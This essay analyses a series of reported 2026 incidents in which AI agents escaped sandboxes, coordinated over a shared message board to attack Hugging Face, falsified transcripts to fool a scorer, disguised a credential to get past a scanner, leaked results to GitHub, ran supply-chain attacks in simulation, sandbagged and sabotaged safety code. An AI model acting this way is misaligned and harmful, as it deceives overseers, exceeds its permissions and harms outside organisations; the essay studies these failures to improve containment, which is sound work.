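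The models' alignment failed too. The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not even have considered their work cheating. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined in anyway. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to a belief that the board's research would be useful and to a general inclination to help "peers". A few agents refused and left. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

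At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample also showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% falsified part of the record of their commands. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigators could read these plans in the agents' reasoning. They would have learned much less from a model that also hid its reasoning, so the incident is weak evidence about the concealment that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear.

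The investigation had limits. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI models that they describe as often unreliable, and they couldn't question the model that drove most of the attack. Their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of both.

### Failures at other developers and testers

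Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured and that the incidents dated back to April. A malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Feedback from real failures had therefore been available for up to three months before the public heard of it. The models' skill determined how much damage a misconfiguration could do, but people could have checked the configuration without using the models.

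In AISI's July test with live internet access, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%). If that rate held for every run, a tester would have had a roughly even chance of seeing an unsanctioned action within the first eight runs. A small pilot with a person watching live might therefore have revealed the problem with fewer runs. However, the rate probably varied a lot between models, since one model took nearly all the actions.

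Models from Meta and Google were involved in cases at an outside tester, so the problem extended beyond the two companies that got the most publicity. According to Dubach, OpenAI has also said that incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. A developer that sends a model out for independent testing has to trust the tester's containment.

### The September escape

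After July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while staff hardened the research environments and had red teams attack them. By late August, OpenAI was adding a second layer of network isolation, independent of the sandbox.

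On 20 September, a model in training still got out through the DNS error. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent contacted an outside chatbot and that OpenAI stopped the affected run. OpenAI began its 11-day halt on about the same day, whereas in July agents had been online for more than 11 days before it began to intervene.

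OpenAI had learned to respond much faster, but its barrier still had a gap. Either the red-teaming missed the configuration error or somebody introduced it afterwards. OpenAI had warned in its August report that security gaps like this appear by accident as systems change, and that checking a guarantee once isn't enough. An ordinary program that regularly sent DNS requests from inside the sandbox might well have found the error before a model did.

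### California's case

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its conduct amounts to a public nuisance. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* calls the suit the first by a state over these cyberattacks.

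Bonta's count of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint says the company reported more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during testing. Those reports don't amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

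An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the July attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Other companies' failures support the spokesperson's point, but they also make it harder to call the attack rare.

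An event that is unlikely in any single run can still be expected across many runs. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one run out of 100,000. Anyone who watches a few hundred runs will probably never see it happen, but a company that carries out four million should expect about 40 incidents. OpenAI says its investigation covered millions of runs, so even very rare behaviour would have appeared many times.

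OpenAI relies on monitoring, but the suit also cites its early October report that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A monitor that would have caught the July agents might therefore fail against agents that can switch it off.

### Old errors

Many security engineers would side with California on foreseeability, at least for the design of the sandbox. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the main lessons are "older than the headline". Those lessons are to isolate whatever executes code, give each account as little access as possible, replace credentials often and watch automated accounts for odd behaviour. According to the article, only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new. OpenAI largely agrees, writing in its technical report that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite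 the rules of security intrusions".

Even the message board had a precedent. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how a confined program can leak information through resources it shares with other programs. Thousands of supposedly separate agents shared one such resource, Artifactory.

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) examined how to contain an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people who talk to it. The July agents had far more freedom than an oracle, since they could run commands, install software and use a service connected to the internet.

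James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy (2016) came closer to anticipating what happened. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, they warned that testing a highly capable AI might itself be unsafe, because many natural goals would give the system a reason to tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous. They therefore wanted containers that could hold an AI whose abilities and motives were unknown. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents tampered with their test environment to get a better score.

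OpenAI could have read both papers closely without finding the flaws in Artifactory, because their warnings were too general to identify which component would fail. But the papers gave it a reason to ask what would happen if a model attacked every service it could reach. The table compares what people knew before July with what the incident added.

| What went wrong | What people knew beforehand | What the incident added |
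|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed agents could use a service connected to the internet | Isolation has to cover every connected service | Agents found several unknown flaws in one service within weeks |
| Many jobs shared one login | Accounts should be separate and have minimal access | Little |
| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning in these tests | OpenAI already did this in many training runs | Little |
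| Some test tasks were impossible | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | How far persistent agents would go instead of giving up |
| Training rewarded cheating | AI systems had exploited badly designed rewards for at least a decade | Cheating could grow into attacks on outside companies |
| Staff saw an alert but let the run continue | Responders need clear rules for stopping a run | Strange agent behaviour may not look like a security incident |
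| Agents pooled their work | Programs can communicate through what they share | About 700 agents joined an attack that no person had ordered |

OpenAI could have learned a lot about the impossible tasks from its own records. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might have no solution, and OpenAI had never seen a model solve 198 of the tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Dropping the 198 tasks, or giving agents an accepted way to report a broken task, would have removed much of the agents' motive for the attack, though it wouldn't have fixed the sandbox.

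Hugging Face ran into a problem that was harder to foresee when its analysts first tried to examine the attack with commercial frontier models. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A realistic drill could have exposed the problem, but only if somebody had thought to run it with real attack data and the usual commercial tools.

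### New coordination

The main evidence that the July incident revealed something new is how the agents worked together. OpenAI says it was the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence and a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. The group developed rules for who controlled what and when to hold off, though agents still got in each other's way. Some took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances of finishing their tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues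 conclude that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

Pooling discoveries can make escape far more likely. Suppose an escape requires three separate discoveries and each agent has a 1% chance of making any given one. A lone agent makes all three about once in a million attempts. If 1,200 agents work without communicating, the chance that at least one makes all three is about 0.12%. If they share everything they find, somebody will almost certainly make each discovery, and the group escapes more than 99.99% of the time.

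The numbers are invented, but they show a weakness in tests that run agents one at a time. The rule of three assumes independent runs. A developer could use thousands of clean runs with isolated agents to support a very low escape rate for a lone agent and still learn almost nothing about agents that communicate. OpenAI needed agents capable of cooperating to learn how far they would cooperate, so this lesson did depend on more capable systems.

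Agents had begun leaving notes for each other by 12 May, two months before they entered Hugging Face, so their unauthorised communication didn't depend on an attack on another company. OpenAI was training models to work in teams on some tasks, and it now believes the communication began as a side effect of that training. A test in an offline network could have included a shared server and let researchers watch what the agents did with it.

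### Why the warnings didn't stop the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. Some staff had recognised parts of the problem. One team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. The staff who handled the 27 June alert also saw the board and knew that agents were using Artifactory as a route through the network. The leaders of the July response didn't know about the board, so they repaired a break-in without realising that the agents behind it had been working together.

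In August, OpenAI was still reviewing why this happened, but its technical report suggests some reasons. It says agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it may take several specialist teams. A researcher may see an agent's request for a missing file as a curiosity, and a security engineer may never hear about it. The early incidents also did little visible harm. And developers often want a model to find clever shortcuts, which makes it hard to say when a shortcut is cheating.

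The July repair fixed the flaw that agents had just used, but highly persistent agents still shared a service that had internet access. That arrangement made such flaws dangerous, and when evaluations resumed, the agents needed only a different flaw.

OpenAI had enough time to prevent the attack. Agents first got online through Artifactory on 26 May and entered Hugging Face 46 days later, on 11 July. OpenAI blocked the research sandboxes' access to Artifactory the same day it understood what was happening. This crude measure held up research, but it would have worked just as well in May. In this case the feedback came in time, but OpenAI had it for more than six weeks without acting on it.

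The company has since reversed the burden of proof for severe alerts. Mowshowitz had criticised OpenAI in 2025 for seeming to demand overwhelming evidence of danger before it would hold back. In June, the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule may be hard to keep if false alarms are frequent, because each one interrupts expensive work.

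Other developers can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. In a framework published on 16 September, OpenAI promises to lean towards disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain.

A detailed account of a failure may still leave its cause unclear. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should also find out whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would reliably address its causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Without one, a developer might close the route that agents used in July but leave in place the training that led them to look for it.

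OpenAI's own review suggests that training played a part. In a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Some agents earned rewards this way, which made the behaviour more likely. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed, so the model was practising the behaviour while OpenAI's staff left the problem alone.

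## Ways to get feedback before wide release

The attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI valuable feedback, but some of the harm fell on another company. Developers can learn some of the same things earlier or more safely. They can let a few employees use a model under close watch, test a new safeguard on the record of an old incident, or have their best current models attack the containment meant for future models. They can also put a model in a simulated environment, or deliberately train one to misbehave.

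None of these methods requires a public release, but they differ in how early they can start and in what they need from the model.

| Method | When it can start | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Limited internal use | Once staff can do real work with the model | Handle long, open-ended tasks |
| Replaying an incident | After the first recorded incident | Nothing, because an earlier model supplied the behaviour |
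| Testing by current models | Before the next model's training | Find unknown flaws and report them honestly |
| Simulated surroundings | During training | Act competently, and much as it would in the real world |
| Deliberate misbehaviour | As soon as a model can learn the behaviour | Misbehave well enough to challenge the safeguard |

### Limited use inside the company

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. The company had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods and let some employees use it under monitoring. On 20 July, OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong.

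In one case, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site that the sandbox was supposed to block. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. This one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the posting but couldn't undo the leak, because other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record entries cited it, though the leak seems to have been harmless.

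In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to recover them from the scoring system. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential, and wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that this was to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time isn't enough, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result nobody would approve.

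OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to remember instructions better, because the company's models tended to lose track of them on long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at the problem. OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company restored limited access. OpenAI says that improving the model's results on the new evaluations also made it behave more safely in real use.

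All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has favoured iterative deployment for years and says the experience reinforced the value of that approach. Its account does not include the number of employees, sessions or failures. OpenAI itself also rated the misbehaviour that its new safeguards missed as low severity. In one of those cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before taking effect.

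The GitHub case also weakens the claim that only real use could have revealed such failures, because an internal evaluation that ran for long enough exposed the behaviour.

A small internal trial will miss rare failures that public use would reveal. Suppose 1,000 internal sessions pass without a serious failure. The rule of three puts the failure rate in similar sessions below about 0.3%, but ten million public sessions with a 0.3% failure rate would include 30,000 failures. Employees also have less varied needs than the public, and few of them are trying to abuse the model.

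Monitored use also gives feedback only on the activity being monitored. In its account, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since access had resumed several weeks earlier. The same day that account appeared, the company's investigators linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents were taking a test, and OpenAI hadn't applied its AI monitors to it.

METR had warned about such risks 18 months earlier, in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that developers and evaluators put too much weight on testing models just before release. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it in secret, or the model could pursue unintended goals during training or internal work. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars because cars mainly endanger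 the people who use them. METR instead compares developing powerful models to research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security has to begin long before there is a product to sell.

This argument counts against careless internal use as much as against careless release. Pausing access to a model stops harm from its use, but someone can still steal it, so a pause doesn't remove all the risk created by training it. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use at the latest, and to secure their models before building stronger ones. It also asked them to disclose how they make these decisions and to protect whistleblowers better. It still considered tests before release necessary.

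The Hugging Face attack supports METR's case. OpenAI says the model that drove the attack was one of several research models it never intended to release, so a rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered it. OpenAI has since moved closer to METR's position. In August 2026, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. Months earlier, it had paused the long-running model only in response to failures.

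### Replaying an incident

In a replay, a developer runs the record of an old incident through a new safeguard to see whether and when the safeguard would have raised an alarm. This puts nobody at risk because no model is acting.

OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face incident and reported the result in October 2026. According to Business Today, the new monitoring system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

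OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and the central stopping system may need another 35 seconds, so a run should end about an hour after the trouble starts. That would have been soon enough in July, but it may be too slow for agents that need only minutes.

The 30-minute figure also depends on which event counts as the escape. If OpenAI counted from the bypass of its network controls on 9 July, an alert 30 minutes later would still have come in time to protect Hugging Face, but almost two days after agents had got back online.

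A replay can't show how a model would react to the new safeguard, because the recorded agents acted without it. The safeguard would have changed events from the first alert onward. After a halt, other agents might have tried a different route, hidden their plans or given up. The July agents shared what they learned, so one agent's failure could have helped the rest.

Suppose a monitor catches each harmful action with 95% probability, independently of the others, and an agent makes up to 20 attempts. If the monitor blocks the actions it catches but lets the agent continue, at least one attempt gets through 64% of the time. If it halts the agent at the first catch, the agent succeeds only when its first attempt gets through, which happens 5% of the time. A replay would score both designs at 95%.

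A developer can avoid some of this by running the model again in a reconstruction of the incident, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, so that the model can respond to the safeguard. But OpenAI notes that the model may not attempt the same misbehaviour again, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If the misbehaviour doesn't recur, the safeguard might have worked, or the model might have done something else by chance. To tell which, the developer needs to compare many runs with the safeguard to many without it.

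Anthropic has also tested new safeguards against old cases. After its models misused real websites, it built tools to detect and block such behaviour. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the tools blocked every reported case. This is a sensible minimum, since a safeguard that misses a known failure isn't ready. But even blocking all 20 cases in a random sample of future ones would be compatible with missing up to 14% of the rest. Cases that engineers knew about while building the tools are weaker evidence than a random sample.

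The same problem arises when a developer trains a model on an incident and then tests it on a similar one. The model may have learned only to handle that situation. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a few days after publishing it to clarify which alignment tests the company had constructed after training. In the revision, OpenAI also cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

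### Current models as testers of the next containment

A developer can't test a model's training sandbox with the model itself, because that model doesn't exist yet. The best substitute is usually the strongest model the developer already has. After the escape on 20 September, OpenAI used teams of agents, run by its most cyber-capable models, to look for weaknesses in its research environments.

ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement on the results. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from virtual machines and a hidden means of communicating through shared hardware. OpenAI used the discoveries to strengthen its defences before resuming training, and contributed fixes to open-source software. It has reserved substantial computing power for continuous tests of this kind, and now includes them in the safety cases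 it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

OpenAI's main result was that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This wording leaves open whether they found a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would have noticed. The result depends on both the isolation and the monitoring, so it would no longer hold if the monitoring failed.

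Even when a model finds no flaws in a test environment, there may be some that it can't detect. Suppose an environment has ten flaws and the current model can find eight. After engineers repair those eight, the same model will find nothing in another search, though two flaws remain. If its successor has an independent 50% chance of finding each one, it has a 75% chance of finding at least one. The repairs are still worth making because each one also protects against every later model.

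METR advises developers to forecast what future models will be able to do, and not to train any that existing safeguards can't handle. To follow this advice, a developer could measure how much better each new model is at escaping and leave a margin for the next. In March 2026, AISI published a tool for such measurements, SandboxEscapeBench, which it describes as the first systematic benchmark of whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. Forecasts can be wrong, as AISI found with its Zero Energy network. Engadget reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

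Telling a model to try to escape tests whether it can, but not whether it would do so unasked. A misaligned model might also not report a flaw it finds. Staff can plant known flaws and check how many the model reports, but a clever model might report those and withhold a real one. Using models from more than one developer would make it harder for a model to hide a flaw.

The results apply to a particular model, and they would become outdated sooner if models began to learn from their users. Developers now fix a model's internal parameters before release and change them only in separate updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a coding assistant that would keep learning in use. Security researchers might teach it more about attacks, and users who complain about refusals might teach it to refuse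 less. After six months, it could behave differently from the model that the evaluators tested. The essay suggests retesting such a model once it drifts past set limits, but the model might learn from the tests how to pass them. The essay describes frontier models that learn this way as still some way off.

### Simulated attacks on simulated people

Developers can use a simulation to test whether a model would attack outsiders without being asked to. This isn't safe to test on the live internet, where AISI's agents targeted real people in July. In September, the institute tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation.

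The model could carry out a supply-chain attack, putting malicious code into software that other people rely on. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

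At these rates, a tester who ran each model ten times would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one completed attack from Astra and a 48% chance from Sol. The behaviour was therefore easier to find in Astra, the more capable model, but a tester could also have found it in Sol by running it enough times.

The simulation's automated replies probably also affected the result. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the older models never did. The reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. But many real agents work for hours with nobody there to answer, so the test may be realistic in this respect. Attacks became rare once the instructions set clear limits.

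Another simulation gave the opposite ranking, with 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol, according to Socket. OpenAI says its alignment evaluations as a whole show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better in most situations and much worse in a particular one. A developer that relied on either simulation alone would be misled about which model was safer.

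AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. A model that spots signs of a simulation may behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it believes nobody will get hurt, so the results could be off in either direction. Such signs can be hard to remove. In April, AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

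Simulations also leave out features of real companies. According to Help Net Security, Zero Energy had no real users, cloud identity services or accumulated old equipment. Old equipment would probably have made the attack easier, while a security team would have made it harder. AISI could base its supply-chain test on an incident it had already seen, and it thinks researchers can find many related failures this way. But it calls how to spot failures that no earlier model has shown an urgent and open technical question.

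### The dispute over offline training

OpenAI now trains its frontier models in simulated environments too. It has built an "offline world" of stored web pages, where models can practise browsing, searching and using applications without reaching live sites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. It intends to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't said how good those safeguards would have to be.

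According to the French publication Techniques de l'Ingénieur, Anthropic considers complex web research difficult to simulate faithfully in offline training. A stored copy of a page may be accurate, but live sites change, reject requests and break.

Others object to the burden of isolating models. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, quoted by the Greek news site InfoCom, said in September that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. He was tired of being told to just unplug the models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that fully separating the data centres from the internet would mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify this for a company acting alone. OpenAI's less drastic approach cuts off the models without moving the researchers.

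Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations on 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy. It had found models submitting forms against instructions, including a police tip with invented information, and getting around restrictions on paid data. It moved some public tests offline or dropped them. The companies therefore seem to agree that live access is currently too dangerous for many tests, though they may disagree about how much a model can learn without it.

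The incidents at Anthropic give some support to both sides. Researchers could easily use a copy of a form to test whether a model submits it against instructions. In another case, a scientific tool on a university's website returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script and used it to run commands on the server. A simulation would have revealed this behavior only if its builders had included faulty tools with real weaknesses.

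Training a model offline also delays finding out how it behaves on the live web. The developer could first give it web access during limited internal use, with permission to visit only a few sites and a person ready to stop the run. Otherwise, the model will first use the live web when customers start using it. Before the model has web access, training offline protects outsiders, provided that the environment really is offline. The third-party test environment described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was connected to the internet, which made the company's three breaches possible.

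### Models that misbehave by design

Researchers can build a dangerous behaviour into a model, without waiting for it to arise, and see whether a safeguard detects it. Because they put the behaviour there, they know what the safeguard should find.

In December 2025, AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that tested ten ways to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Methods that relied on the models' answers failed, and methods that examined their internal activity were more promising but still fallible. Further training on a single correct example consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement didn't prove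 that a model had been sandbagging. These findings matter for containment because a model could pass an escape test by deliberately failing to escape.

A simpler approach is to tell an ordinary model to misbehave. OpenAI instructed Astra-class models to evade the monitors that read their reasoning, and they could do so under some conditions. OpenAI saw no sign that the models were hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, and it thinks the danger may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This test shows what the monitors might miss if a model tried to evade them on its own, but not how likely that is.

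The main objection to such experiments is that faults that testers build in may differ from those that arise naturally. Training a model to misbehave on a particular signal may leave traces that a naturally deceptive model wouldn't have, and a detector might pick up those traces instead of the deception. Good results from such a detector would be weak evidence that it works on naturally deceptive models. Bad results are more informative, because a safeguard that can't catch a model its own testers built to deceive is unlikely to be reliable against a more skilled deceiver. It might still catch a less skilled one, since AISI's first team was trying to fool the second.

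Anthropic partly avoided the problem in an experiment published in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments used in developing Claude. The model learned to cheat, as expected. But IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, none of which it had been trained to do. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the code about 12% of the time.

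The experiment shows how a standard safeguard performed against faults that nobody had designed, though not how often such faults arise in ordinary training, because the researchers had still arranged the first step. After conventional safety training based on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer that had tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

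## How long one can afford to wait

A developer that discovers its safety training works only in chat still has to find a better method, and its next model may be ready before that method is. Whether it is safe to wait for such discoveries depends on how fast models improve, how long a fix takes, and whether anyone can undo the harm done in the meantime.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". By then, companies have an interest in keeping the technology, and other people have adjusted their habits to it.

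According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Collingridge also proposed ways out of the dilemma, which later writers have partly neglected. He advised keeping several technical options open and choosing systems whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure, because they are expensive to reverse. Frontier AI looks increasingly like that kind of project, since its developers depend on huge data centres. A sandbox is easier to change, and OpenAI changed much of its isolation within weeks in 2026, though this delayed some research. The dilemma is therefore severe for the industry as a whole but fairly mild for a single barrier, as long as the barrier's failure does no permanent damage.

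Regulators have often escaped the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators did well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as a new engine that may be hard to understand but emits known gases. They also did well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where engineers build in several layers of protection and competent organisations run the systems. They had more trouble with newly discovered causes of harm, harms that depend on how people respond, and technologies with broad, loosely defined uses.

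Containment is easier in some ways, because engineers understand the networks that carry data out of a sandbox and only a few companies train the largest models. But agents that recruit each other to attack an outside company are a newer cause of harm. The article warns that adding controls later, as governments did with polluting cars, counts as a success only if nothing collapses or changes irreversibly in the meantime.

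### Lead time and doubling time

Two numbers turn "too little time" into something one can calculate: the lead time from warning to working safeguard, L, and the doubling time, D, in which some measure of capability doubles. While the developer is building the safeguard, the measure grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Over a lead time of 12 months, a doubling time of four months means growth by a factor of 8, and a doubling time of seven months means growth by a factor of about 3.3.

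| Lead time | D = 3 months | D = 4 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 256 | 64 | 10.8 |

The usual estimates of D come from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. AISI later estimated a little over four months, using an 80% success rate instead. METR has since corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The best models have reached that limit, so the current doubling time can't be read from METR's chart with confidence.

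The same numbers give a deadline. If an existing safeguard will fail once capability has grown by a factor of K, the developer has to start on its replacement within

D × log₂(K) − L

months. If K is 8, capability has to double three times, which takes 12 months at D = 4 and 21 months at D = 7. A replacement that takes a year to build therefore has to start immediately in the faster case and can wait nine months in the slower one. At D = 3, it is already three months late.

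OpenAI's 2026 failures give an idea of real lead times. There were 128 days between 26 May, when agents first got online through the company's package service, and 1 October, when training resumed with the models cut off from the internet. If capability doubles every four months, it would roughly have doubled in that time. OpenAI seems to have spent much of the period recognising the problem, since cutting off the service took less than a day. A company can shorten such a lead time a lot without new science. A reliable test for hidden intentions might have a lead time of many years, and the formula would then give factors so large that they show little more than that the test would arrive too late.

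### Why task length is not danger

K is hard to find because a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't twice as dangerous, and safeguards don't weaken at a steady rate as time horizons grow. AISI's Zero Energy network stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time but never stopped GPT-6 Astra, and AISI could not have predicted from a doubling time which model would get through. A network with no outside connection might work just as well after capability has grown eightfold, whereas a person who reads transcripts may be unable to follow them after it has doubled.

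The 50% success rate isn't especially relevant to safety either. An attacker with a thousand independent attempts needs only a 0.3% chance per attempt to succeed at least once about 95% of the time, while an attacker that has to stay unnoticed on its only attempt needs a success rate far above 50%. Danger also depends on what a model can reach, what it tries to do and who is defending. The agents that broke into Hugging Face benefited from working credentials that had been left exposed, and finding those isn't a long task.

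A developer would do better to estimate D for a measure closely tied to the safeguard, such as how often successive models escape from a copy of the sandbox with known flaws. Such a measure would have fewer data points than METR's, and if the escape rate jumped straight from 0% to 100%, it would give no doubling time. General measures can still help a developer judge whether it has months or years, but not when a particular barrier will fail.

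### A choice with invented numbers

Imagine that a dangerous system will cause a loss of 100 unless a safeguard works when it arrives. A safeguard built now, from theory and tests on weaker systems, would work with probability 0.3. One built after learning from a more capable system would work with probability 0.8, but would be ready in time only with probability t. Acting now avoids an expected loss of 30, and waiting avoids 80t. Waiting is better if

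0.8t > 0.3, so t > 0.375

Even though the later safeguard is much more likely to work, a developer with less than a 37.5% chance of finishing it in time should build the worse one now.

The developer can also act now and keep learning, then replace the early safeguard if the better one is ready. When t is 0.5, it has the better safeguard half the time and the early one otherwise, so the chance that its safeguard works is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. That avoids an expected loss of 55, compared with 40 from waiting alone and 30 from acting now alone. Both are worth doing if early work costs less than the 15 it adds to waiting alone, and later learning costs less than the 25 it adds to acting now alone.

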